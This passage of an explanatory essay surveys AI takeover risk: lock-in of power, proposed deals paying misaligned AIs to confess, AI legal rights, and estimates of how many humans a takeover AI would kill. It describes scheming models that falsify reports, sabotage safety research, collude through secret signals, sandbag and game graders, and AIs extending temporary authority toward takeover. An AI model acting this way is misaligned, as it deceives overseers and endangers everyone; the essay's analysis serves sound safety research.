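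Under these conditions, Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The Sun's expansion will make Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, so lasting longer than that would require moving into space. They name few things that could still end the institution: an alien civilisation, running out of usable energy, or a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. It could also choose to stop or hand over power, if its values favoured doing so.

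They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone would choose it or that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They also assume that AIs can be reliably given particular values, but the opening case begins with a failure to do that. Misaligned AIs that took over because alignment is hard might be unable to align their successors. Their civilisation could then drift or split into factions, and its values would not be locked in.

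If the AIs' values kept changing but no faction ever had a reason to share power with humans, humans would be permanently disempowered under a succession of different rulers. Losing human control for good therefore requires less than *AGI and Lock-in* sets out to prove. It requires only that whoever rules is always stronger than humans and never chooses to give power back.

### Other ways for early events to last

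Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, extends the argument beyond a single dominant regime. MacAskill argues that the past has been in constant flux because of particular causes, and that advanced technology could remove them. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He is responding to people who think that the effects of almost anything we do will eventually disappear.

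Death is one of those causes. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers have also never been able to determine what the next generation would believe. If most new beings are AIs, whoever makes them can choose their preferences. A dictator could then create a population that could never want to rebel, and wouldn't need to watch it. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

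Change also comes from new inventions and from conquest. Inventions would become rarer as a civilisation approached the limit of what it could discover. Conquest could stop if one power came to rule everywhere, or if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence might have this advantage between star systems. Whoever settled them first could then keep them for good, and settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technology. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

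Misaligned AIs would have from the start several of these advantages in holding on to power. They don't age, they can copy themselves, and they may be able to choose what their successors want.

Rulers also wouldn't need a permanent hold on power at the beginning. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years. If the chance stays at 10% in each later period, the government has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the chance halves with each period, while the periods double in length, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The outcome depends on whether the government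 keeps becoming more secure from one period to the next, which past rulers rarely managed for long.

People might give AIs limited and apparently temporary authority, such as running the defences during an emergency, and the AIs might use it to make the next extension hard to refuse. MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be achievable, before the technology for permanent control exists.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal chances. If there is a one in three chance that events this century settle which it will be, and otherwise the chances stay equal, the expected variance falls by a third, but the average value of the future doesn't change. His figure is therefore an estimate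 of how much this century will decide, not a forecast that a third of the future's value will be lost.

He thinks human extinction and disempowerment by AI would together account for less than half of the reduction, or less than about a sixth of today's variance. His estimate of a one-third reduction is a personal judgement. It rests partly on the likely arrival of AGI, for which he cites a forecast of 77% by 2045 from the prediction site Metaculus, and partly on how often people with power have tried to keep it. Somebody who thought misaligned AI was more likely to take over would divide the variance differently.

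If he is roughly right, repairing the AIs in time would still leave much undecided, including whether a government uses the obedient AIs to stay in power permanently. Giving a small group emergency powers over AI to raise *r*, the chance of correction, could lower *G*, the value of the future afterwards.

### What people could still undo, and for how long

Put in order, these accounts give a rough sequence of losses, though a fast takeover could skip most of it.

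| What people have lost | What they could still do | What would end that option |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work from a widely used model | Retrain it, replace it or switch it off, at a cost | No staff or substitute left to do the work |
| An understanding of how their economy runs | Halt it together with their rivals and investigate | AIs control the evidence, or a halt would threaten survival |
| Their importance as workers and taxpayers | Vote, legislate and enforce the law | Enforcement depends on AIs that might refuse |
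| Command of the police and armed forces | Resist, or exploit divisions among the AIs | The AIs become far stronger than any human opposition |
| Any means of forcing a change | Wait for the rulers to change their minds | Possibly nothing for millions of years |

The misbehaviour of 2026 belongs in the first row, where people could still undo the losses. How long they would have before the later rows is very uncertain. Christiano guessed that the change from a "kind of weird" world to one that AI has wholly transformed would take 3 to 30 years. His failure story assumes about 3, which seemed a bit fast to him. He thinks a much slower change would be much less dangerous, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. MacAskill expects societies to develop many of the relevant technologies within years or decades. Neither of them estimates how much of the period would be left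 after a visible failure. If Kokotajlo is right, the time when people can still act usefully could end well before the first loss that everyone recognises as serious.

People can also lengthen the period without repairing any AI. A firm can keep enough staff who know how to do the work by hand, and a government can keep some police and soldiers who don't rely on AI to receive or carry out orders. Christiano thinks reducing dependence enough to survive a cascade of failures would take an explicit, large-scale effort, which might be very expensive. It costs least before the dependence has grown, when the firms that would have to pay for it can still manage without the model.

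## Deals with misaligned AIs while humans still hold power

Firms and governments that can manage without AI keep the power to correct it, and could also use that power to bargain. A *deal* is a promise to reward a misaligned AI for revealing its misalignment or otherwise cooperating. A deal might expose faults that tests miss, or give an AI a reason not to help with a takeover. The AI's demands would depend mainly on what it could get by refusing.

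### What a weak schemer could offer

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) begins with a fictional AI company in March 2028 whose model, CoCo-Q, does all of its software engineering. CoCo-Q is a schemer, meaning that it hides its aims and behaves well to gain power later. It would like to rule the world but knows it is too weak, so it mostly does its job. Occasionally it sabotages safety research, where bad work is hard to spot, and nobody catches it. In December the company deploys a successor, CoCo-R, which can do AI research without people, and this eventually leads to AI takeover. Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have stopped the company from deploying CoCo-R.

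The proposal concerns AIs that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI could demonstrate how it deceives people, stop its sabotage, point out security holes, and reveal the signals that its copies use to collude. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could spend part of the money on anything harmless once people had partly checked its help. Most of the money would stay invested until civilisation was stable and people had the tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The company would therefore have to store the model and records of what the model did.

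CoCo-Q might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. Better models will soon replace it, so it gains from a takeover only if a later AI wins and then does something for it. The later AI might share its goals, but that doesn't help an AI that wants something for itself. CoCo-Q could try to train its successor to serve it, but it would have to do this in secret, and its makers failed at the same task while working openly. It could also hope for gratitude, which Redwood Research compares to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will pay, a strategy with a mixed record. Humans have an advantage over a future AI because they already exist and can discuss terms.

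In the opening case, everybody already knows that the model falsifies reports, so a confession to that would add little, but nobody knows what else it does. In the earlier example of the company that retrained its model until one version passed its tests, 10 of every 30 versions that passed had hidden faults, which rerunning the same tests could not reveal. If half of those 10 knew of their fault and took a deal to reveal it, the company could discard them, and the proportion of faulty models would fall from a third to a fifth.

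### When an AI would accept

A small model shows how the price rises with the AI's power. Let *t* be the chance that the AI takes over if it refuses the deal, and let *s* be the share of the future that humans promise it. Let *h* be the chance that humans keep control if it accepts, and *c* the chance that they then keep their promise. Suppose the AI has linear preferences, so each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last. It accepts if

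**c × h × s > t**

Suppose, for illustration, that c = 0.5 and h = 0.8, so a promised share is worth 40% of its face value to the AI. An AI with a 0.01% chance of taking over would then accept any share of the future above 0.025%, while one with a 20% chance would want more than 50%.

By contrast, an AI that a tiny amount would satisfy would be about as happy with its payment as with the whole universe. It therefore compares a 40% chance of getting what it wants with *t*, its chance of taking over. It accepts in both cases, and would refuse only if *t* were above 40%.

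Humans also have a limit on how much they would give up. Suppose later AIs have a 30% chance of taking over, and the weak AI's help would cut this to 20%. People with linear preferences would then gain from giving up anything less than 12.5% of the future, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.7. The AI wants 0.025%, so there is plenty of room for a bargain.

Now suppose that if the stronger AI refuses, it has a 20% chance of taking over and the later AIs together have another 20%. Humans keep control with a probability of 60% if it refuses and 80% if it accepts, so they should offer at most 25% of the future. If the AI trusted them completely, 25% would be the least it would accept. Because it trusts them only halfway, it wants 50%, which is more than they should offer. People who thought half the future was nearly as good as all of it might still give it half.

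When humanity and one AI are the only parties and both have linear preferences, any gain for one is a loss for the other. These examples differ because the weak AI's help protects humans against a third party.

*Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an earlier proposal, gives a more general condition, in which the AI need not be the one that takes over. It cooperates if

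**U(payment) × P(humans win) > [U(AI takeover) − U(payment)] × P(its defection makes humans lose)**

where U is the value the AI places on an outcome. Suppose humans win with a probability of 75% if the AI defects and 80% if it cooperates, and read P(humans win) as the 75%. If the AI values a takeover at 100, it cooperates for any payment worth more than 6.25. If it values the takeover at only 10, because the winner would have different goals, 0.625 is enough. The proposal therefore recommends varying the training of each generation, for example by changing the order of the data, so that if two generations do turn out misaligned, they are less likely to want the same thing.

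Neither condition includes everything an AI would consider. A promise of half the future is harder to believe than a promise of a thousandth, so *c* should fall as *s* rises. The AI might be deleted after a failed takeover, which makes the deal more attractive, but it might also be deleted after confessing. An easily satisfied AI might expect kind humans to give it what it wants even without a deal. The AI may also misjudge its own chances, or prefer a small reward now to a large one in 50 years. And it could accept the deal and keep plotting, in which case humans would gain nothing from the deal.

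### Obstacles that multiply

Researchers studying the obstacles to such deals find that a deal depends on what the AI and humans each gain and how far each trusts the other. They argue that these four factors roughly multiply, so there is no deal if any of them is zero. But they think the factors are rarely zero, so no single obstacle should rule out every deal, and a generous offer can partly make up for weak trust.

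That is less comforting when several of the factors are merely low. Suppose an AI would help a company for $60 million and the company would pay up to $100 million. If each thinks there is a 70% chance the other will keep its word, the AI needs an offer of at least about $86 million, but the company will offer at most $70 million. They won't reach a deal, even though both would have gained from the exchange. If the AI's price had been $20 million, any offer from about $29 million to $70 million would have worked.

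The gains from deals could also be small for reasons unrelated to trust. If AI progress is fast, there may be little time between the first AI worth making a deal with and the first one so powerful that it would refuse. A deal with an early AI also gives it influence that a later AI might otherwise have had, so it matters how the early AI would use that influence. If it wanted to rule cruelly over other digital minds, people might prefer to risk a later AI gaining the influence instead.

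How much humans need to trust the AI depends on what they are buying.

| What humans buy | When they can check it | How much of the AI must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | Often at once | One copy in one conversation |
| Help with safety research | At once for some work, after years for other work | Perhaps many copies over a long period |
| A promise not to attempt takeover | Mostly much later, with better tools | Nearly every copy with a real opportunity |

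The last of these would be the most valuable if it were reliable, but people have the least reason to trust it. Evidence is a more realistic thing to bargain for, because a company can inspect it before paying and doesn't depend on the AI's goodwill afterwards. It is also the easiest to get from a model like the one in the opening case, which may behave differently from one task to the next and have no settled goals that could bind all its copies.

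### Whether either side can trust the other

An AI has good reasons to doubt a human promise. The law doesn't treat it as a person, so it can't sue. Its developers largely decide what it sees, so they could fake the offer, the bank account and the news coverage of both. They could also wipe its memory of the negotiation and keep the information it gave them. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals, told Transformer (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*) that developers have a special incentive to trick AIs into revealing their misalignment, so AIs will be wary.

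The foundation is meant to help with this, because the AI would mainly have to trust its trustees instead of the company. Companies could also favour quick payments that they can't take back, and build a record of keeping small promises. To make it safer for an AI to negotiate, a company could tell every model, including an aligned one, to bargain as if it were misaligned, so that a model's willingness to negotiate wouldn't reveal whether it is misaligned.

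Some researchers add that an AI good enough at AI research to be dangerous would know how hard it is to fake evidence, and that developers who could make an AI believe anything would have little to fear from it. These arguments are only partly reassuring, because developers can already implant false beliefs in models fairly well, and larger models don't seem to resist any better. Redwood Research also points out that developers might deceive an early AI well enough to keep it from attempting takeover, yet be unable to control a later one. In that case, they would have lost the early AI's help by deceiving it.

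Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, and two colleagues have proposed that AI companies adopt formal honesty policies. Real offers would carry a tag identifying them to the AI as honest, and the company would compensate an AI that it had deceived for a safety test. Giving up deception altogether would be difficult because, as Transformer notes, many training and testing methods depend on it. A tag would let companies keep most of those methods, but they could never attach it to a false offer, even when lying seemed most worthwhile.

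The people making the offer may also have no right to make it. A company can promise money or computing time, but it has no right to give away even 0.025% of the long-term future. Governments might object strongly to employees bargaining privately with a system they know is misaligned. Such a system might also be an excellent manipulator, and if these negotiations became normal, individual researchers might start their own. Supporters reply that companies can begin with payments within their authority and governments can take over when the stakes are higher. This is sensible, but it mostly limits early deals to AIs that want something modest.

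For AIs that want more, *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests promising payments that are very large by today's standards and settling the exact amount later. A civilisation spreading through space could easily afford this, and many of the people who made the promise might still be alive to keep it. But whoever controls the resources by then could still refuse to pay.

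Humans also need a way to tell whether a confession is true. Once models have read about such deals, an aligned one might ask for payment because that seemed to be the expected response. "I was planning to take over" is weak evidence, since an aligned model could easily say it too. A company can instead pay for evidence that outsiders can check. If a model suddenly does much better on a dangerous task without further training, it was probably holding back before. A list of security holes that it had planted would be more alarming. A secret phrase that makes other copies misbehave is harder to interpret, because the AI might have devised the trick to get paid.

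Rewarding confessions in training would push every model towards reporting that it is misaligned, whether or not it is. A promised payment avoids this because it relies on goals the model already has.

The payment could still create bad incentives. An article in Transformer describes a hypothetical company that pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI might decide to scheme so that it could sell the evidence. A company could reduce this danger by paying once for full disclosure and excluding any scheme that began after the offer. Paying each AI just enough to make cooperation worthwhile would also reward a ruthless AI more than one with scruples about hurting people. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* instead proposes basing the payment on how much the disclosure is worth to humans.

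Even supporters expect modest benefits. The same proposal includes a guess that such promises are perhaps 100 to 1,000 times less important than alignment. Another rough calculation covers a leading AI company that promises 10% of its equity to AIs that cooperate. It assumes a 20% chance that AIs have goals far from the intended ones and hide this, a 7.5% chance that the promise changes whether they cooperate, and a 17-percentage-point cut in the risk of takeover if they do. Multiplying these together, and then by 55% because people might learn of the scheming anyway, gives a reduction in risk of about 0.14 percentage points. If people knew for certain that the AIs were scheming, the same assumptions would give only about 0.3 points, because a confession would tell them less.

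The calculation's author warns against taking the figures at face value, but the figures suggest that deals would raise *r*, the chance of correction, only slightly. Deals may still be worth the money, since even a slightly better chance of saving most of the future is valuable, and promising payment costs little if no AI earns it.

### An offer that a real model accepted

Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, have tested a real offer on Claude 3 Opus. According to Transformer, they wanted to know whether the model would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, objecting also came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. When they offered a deal, the model accepted more than 75% of the time, and they did donate $4,000.

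However, offering the model money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections directly to Fish. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that an AI will be more open if it has an honest alternative, but less to the idea that researchers know what to pay it. It is also weak evidence about how a schemer would behave, because Claude 3 Opus objected to particular tasks, and a model that wants power has more to lose by admitting it.

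Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Transformer also interviewed, warns that even a successful deal could leave the AI worse off. Its developers might respond to the confession by retraining it or keeping it out of use, which would end its chance to pursue its goals. A developer could compensate it for that loss too, but would have to pay more.

### Giving an AI what is cheap to give

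Some researchers argued in 2026 that developers should satisfy an AI's unintended preferences without a special bargain, as long as this takes few resources and they don't catch the AI undermining their control. Their main example is an AI that wants high scores from whatever grades its work. If it can get them only by impressing the grader, it has a reason to hide its mistakes. As in Karnofsky's story, developers who punish it may just teach it to hide them better. If they instead guarantee it nearly the full score, with a small bonus for good work, it has little to gain by cheating. The researchers compare this to hunger, which can drive people to steal when they have no honest way to eat, even though it isn't a bad motive.

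Developers would find out what the AI wants by offering it real choices, such as one between a guaranteed reward and a gamble on a bigger one. They would then provide the reward throughout its normal work. Because the AI gets the reward straight away, it doesn't need to believe that humans will still be in charge decades later. The acceptance condition therefore no longer includes *h*, and an easily satisfied AI cooperates if *c* is greater than *t*.

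This fits the opening case better than a deal with a schemer does, because the model in that case may only want its work to look successful. If its score were already guaranteed, it might honestly report that it had finished only half the job. That would be especially useful in safety research, where people can't reliably reward honesty. But if the false reports are a fixed habit that no longer serves any goal, as some of Greenblatt's examples might be, satisfying the model wouldn't stop them.

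The proposal's supporters describe other limits. Developers may fail to identify what the AI wants. When Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice between payments in a small informal trial, it mostly denied having such preferences. A satisfied AI might also try less hard, because some of its effort may have come from wanting a better score. Extra training might restore that effort but could also make the AI harder to satisfy.

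A more serious problem is that an AI may secretly want power. Suppose 90% of its motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power. If developers satisfy the wish for high scores, the wish for power may drive most of what it does. Fear of losing the guaranteed score would still restrain it somewhat, but it could be more dangerous than before. Developers would need good evidence that the AI didn't want anything more dangerous than high scores. The proposal's supporters see it as a way to get honest help from earlier AIs, and don't expect it to hold back later ones that are vastly more powerful than humanity.

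### Legal rights as an alternative to conflict

Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that humans and capable misaligned AIs will tend to attack each other unless the law gives AIs a peaceful way to pursue their goals. Here, humans attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI attacks by trying to disempower humans. Their basic model gives each side these illustrative payoffs:

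| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI attacks, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the AI faces the same choice. Each side therefore acts reasonably by attacking, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked.

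Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts. An AI could then work, earn money and spend it on its own goals, and both sides would lose that trade if they fought. In their payoff table, attacking a peaceful partner stops being worthwhile only when trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Even then, each side has to believe that the other wants peace, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful.

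Pan thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce over time, but doesn't think deals strictly require them. The law already lets corporations own property and sign contracts, so legal personhood doesn't depend on consciousness. But an AI could also use property to gain power. If it could hire people and buy computers, it might increase its *t* and then ask for more, so *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* would not give a misaligned AI free control over resources it could use for a takeover. Rights might also make a faulty model slower to correct if its maker had to persuade a court before retraining it.

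A more optimistic view is that AIs would keep respecting human property even after they became much stronger. Each generation of AI would expect a better one to replace it, and so would not want to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete. But an AI might instead expect to secure its own position before it could be replaced. Humans have also always grown old and vulnerable, and that has not always stopped them from robbing other groups.

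### "We don't trade with ants"

People who doubt that a far more capable AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants, implying that ants are too weak to have anything we want. One reply is that ants could do a lot for us. They could clean the insides of pipes, find leaks in walls, or leave our kitchens. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost a few dollars. On this view, we don't hire ants because we can't explain the job to them or agree on the pay, and the comparison fails because AIs and humans can talk to each other.

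Sceptics can reasonably reply that being able to talk doesn't secure fair terms if the stronger side can take what it needs or make a replacement. We can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to train them, but we mostly own them and breed them to want what suits us. A sufficiently advanced AI could probably build a machine that did any human job with fewer resources than a human needs to live.

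The principle of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could support themselves by trading with AIs. It implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the stronger party's time is better spent on what it does best. But suppose an AI could do a person's day of work for 10 cents' worth of electricity. It might pay the person 9 cents to do that work, but nobody can live on 9 cents a day. The principle also assumes that both sides keep what they own, and an AI might prefer to take the person's land and build a power station on it.

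The ant argument is therefore a strong objection to relying on trade with AIs that have already won, but a much weaker objection to deals with early AIs. CoCo-Q has reason to make a deal even if it doesn't want human labour, because people can delete it and can offer it a place in a future that it probably can't win by itself. Once AIs can no longer be stopped, humans lose that bargaining power, and what they receive depends on the AIs' other reasons for sparing them.

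## Why an AI in full control might still keep humans alive

An AI that had taken over might spare humans because it would give up very little by doing so. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how much it would give up and how many people would die anyway. He starts with an AI that has no reason to keep anyone alive. It would expand its industry as fast as it could and kill everyone as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans or consuming the biosphere for energy and material.

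An AI with some small reason to save people could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, move everyone into them, and then resume building. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The universe is expanding, so a delay means the AI can reach fewer galaxies. He puts the loss at probably well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have. Leaving the Earth intact would sacrifice more resources than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take only a trillionth.

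### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. It might care about them slightly, or somebody else, such as a distant civilisation, might offer it something in return for keeping them alive.

He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be impatient, and mind a month's delay far more than the number of galaxies lost would suggest. Several AIs might be racing each other for resources, and any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. Or the AI might never act on the motive, just as large organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

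There is also perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, above about one part in a thousand. A motive that large would overcome most of those obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. That raises the chance of a sufficient motive to 72% and leaves a 28% chance that expansion kills most people. He lowers this to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and he puts the chance that expansion kills everyone at 15%. The average share of people who die from expansion is then about 30%: 15 points from extinction, 7 from other cases where most people die, and 7 from cases where fewer do.

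Expansion is only one of three causes of death in the estimate. An AI might also want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, because humans feature so heavily in its training that it could develop strange preferences about them. It might also kill people to win.

| Cause | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that most people die | 15% |
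| Preferences about humans that are fatal to them | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |

Together these give about a 23% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt calls roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the average share who die. That brings the average to about half of the people alive at the time.

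Every percentage here is one person's judgement, and Redwood Research presents the notes as low-effort work on a very speculative subject. The delay is the best-grounded input because it depends on engineering and astronomy, whereas the 85% depends on the psychology of a mind that nobody has built. Greenblatt once gave a 50% chance that AIs that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

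It is easy to see how much depends on the 85%. Let *m* be the chance that the AI has any motive to spare humans, and suppose, as Greenblatt roughly does, that everyone dies if it has none. His total of 50% then implies that about 41% of people die on average when there is a motive, because 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 is 0.5. If nothing else changes,

**expected share of people who die = (1 − m) + 0.41 × m**

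| Chance of any motive to spare humans | Expected share of people who die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 71% | 56% |
| 15% | 91% | 87% |

The middle row is close to what Greenblatt would expect if no outsider ever traded with the AI for human survival, since he has put the chance that the AI itself is slightly kind at 50% or somewhat more. The bottom row follows a reader of the notes who put the chance of even slight care at 10% to 15% at most, and attributed most of that to aliens who might want humans alive. The reader accepts the rest of the argument, so nearly all of the gap between a 25% and an 87% chance of extinction comes from one guess about motives.

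### Deaths during the takeover

Even an AI that would like humans to survive might kill many of them while fighting for control. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI is more likely to kill many people because it has less room for error. If many AIs attempt a takeover, it is also more likely that one of them would benefit from a pandemic, and failed attempts can kill people too.

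Greenblatt keeps the average down to 25% partly because human coups tend to kill few people. Several readers object that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots doesn't need one. Greenblatt replies that mass killing can also backfire. In *AI 2027*, killing humans while the AI was quietly gaining power would only have provoked a stronger response, and by the end the AI no longer needed to kill them. Another reader worried that an AI might start a nuclear war, which Greenblatt guesses would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

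One critic of the estimate thinks it more likely that either nearly everyone or almost no one would die. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, which would give the AI a reason to kill them all. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths may rise more than tenfold. In about half of fatal airliner crashes, everyone on board dies. It is rare for roughly half the passengers to die, because few combinations of speed and angle produce that result. The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would be rational enough to weigh human lives against galaxies, because when today's models defy people, they have mostly lapsed into something like a delusion. The critic expects about 89% of people to die on average after a takeover.

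The critic is probably right that few takeovers would kill exactly half of humanity, but Greenblatt's 50% is an average, and it would be the same if half of takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody. Raising that average to 89% would require total extermination to be much more likely than survival. The airliner example doesn't support that claim. The point about resistance does, unless the AI disarms people before the boiling starts. The shelters in Greenblatt's account require an AI strong enough to move eight billion people indoors without a war.

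### The case that it would kill everyone

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would destroy them. Living things contain energy, and an AI that burned them for fuel could think and build faster, and so reach more galaxies. It could use the biosphere as well as richer energy sources elsewhere. Even if it didn't burn living things, the Earth would freeze if it wrapped the Sun in solar collectors. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a real rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to watch them forever.

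The AI also wouldn't need humans as workers or partners. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell dramatically, and people keep the remaining ones mostly because they like them. Soares agrees that an AI that liked having humans around would keep them. But he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

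Yudkowsky adds that an AI wouldn't spare humans just because doing so would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that leaving a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose the AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the same argument about electricity in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, which is trivial for an AI that harvests stars, but the AI would still have to care whether they lived.

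Another page of the supplement, *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, considers whether AIs might protect humans as people protect nature. Yudkowsky and Soares regard conservation as a peculiar human drive that an AI has no particular reason to share. They don't claim to be certain that everyone would die. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed, and nobody would mention that before the friend put the vial down.

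The $77 comparison refutes the idea that an AI would leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system is big. It doesn't undermine Greenblatt's estimate, which already assumes that an AI with no motive to spare humans would kill everyone. Arnault no doubt spends more than $77 on many things he hardly cares about, so what matters is whether the AI would care about human survival even that much.

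Thompson (2025), an economist, suggests that an AI could instead have a selfish motive for keeping humans alive. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something that humans produce. If people can flee to a rival AI, the first has to treat them tolerably or lose their output. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI will tax them rather than rob them, because ruined people produce less the next year. The worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and it doesn't look far ahead. But like the case for relying on trade with AIs, Thompson's argument fails once machines can do the same work more cheaply than people.

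### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* He also thinks a takeover could easily kill billions of people, but he puts the probability at about 50%, not 99%. He objects that Soares never compares quantities. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would gain the AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. Even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh a gain that small, so the argument has to be about the AI's preferences.

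Humans would spend more than a trillionth of what they have, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many things they barely care about. Christiano's examples include treating fictional characters well and respecting gods whom people are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about humans at all. He could see the chance that an AI cares slightly about humans falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

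He thinks AI is less likely to kill humans out of indifference than for any of three other reasons. AIs at war with one another might strip the Earth of resources because a lead of a few days could decide who wins. A weak AI might kill people because they endanger it, or to carry out a threat it has made. Or an AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

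Soares replied that he hadn't thought about this much, and that he had only meant to answer people who believed an indifferent AI would leave them alone. He doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. He conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, and he didn't claim high confidence that humanity would get nothing. Humanity might end up on an asteroid converted into a computer, or with a star if it was lucky.

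In a later exchange with Yudkowsky about kindness, Christiano pointed out that humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and that they spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. Yudkowsky had attributed this to about ten accidents of human history, such as the way people use empathy to understand one another. Christiano thinks the length of the list counts against Yudkowsky, because if ten separate accidents can each make a species kinder, other minds will probably have had some accidents of their own. AIs are also trained to imitate humans, many of them kind, and rewarded for behaving kindly. Humans became kind without being designed to be, so kindness can evidently arise without a solution to the alignment problem.

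A reader who gives slight care at most a 10% to 15% chance can fairly reply that we are asking only about worlds in which AIs have taken over. If developers had managed to give an AI lasting concern for humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over, so a takeover is evidence that they failed. That evidence is weaker if concern for humans comes in degrees, because an AI might care enough to save them when doing so takes almost no effort or resources, but not enough to leave them in charge.

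The misbehaviour people can already see doesn't settle whether AIs care about humans either. A model that exaggerates its work could still care about its customers, as dishonest people often care about their families. But Greenblatt thinks models oversell their work because training rewarded them for appearing to succeed, and the same training may have rewarded them for appearing kind.

### Why slight care may not buy a slight share

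Another of Greenblatt's readers argues that an AI which cares about humans a billionth as much as about everything else wouldn't necessarily give them a billionth of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would buy only peaches, not 1% apples, unless they also valued variety for its own sake.

Greenblatt's sceptical reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use for its own purposes. It would lose 8 billion points by killing all 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. But suppose the delay needed to save people meant losing one of the billion galaxies it could reach. A galaxy has about 100 billion stars, worth 100 trillion points, so the AI would kill everyone. It would spare them only if it cared about human lives roughly 12,500 times as much.

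Greenblatt replies that by a small motive he means a different kind of care, a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources even after learning how enormous they are. People often have motives like this. For example, few would kill everyone on Earth to get a spare galaxy, even among those who try to judge actions purely by the total good they do. The reader who raised the objection thinks such motives are natural for humans but unlikely in AIs trained by reinforcement learning.

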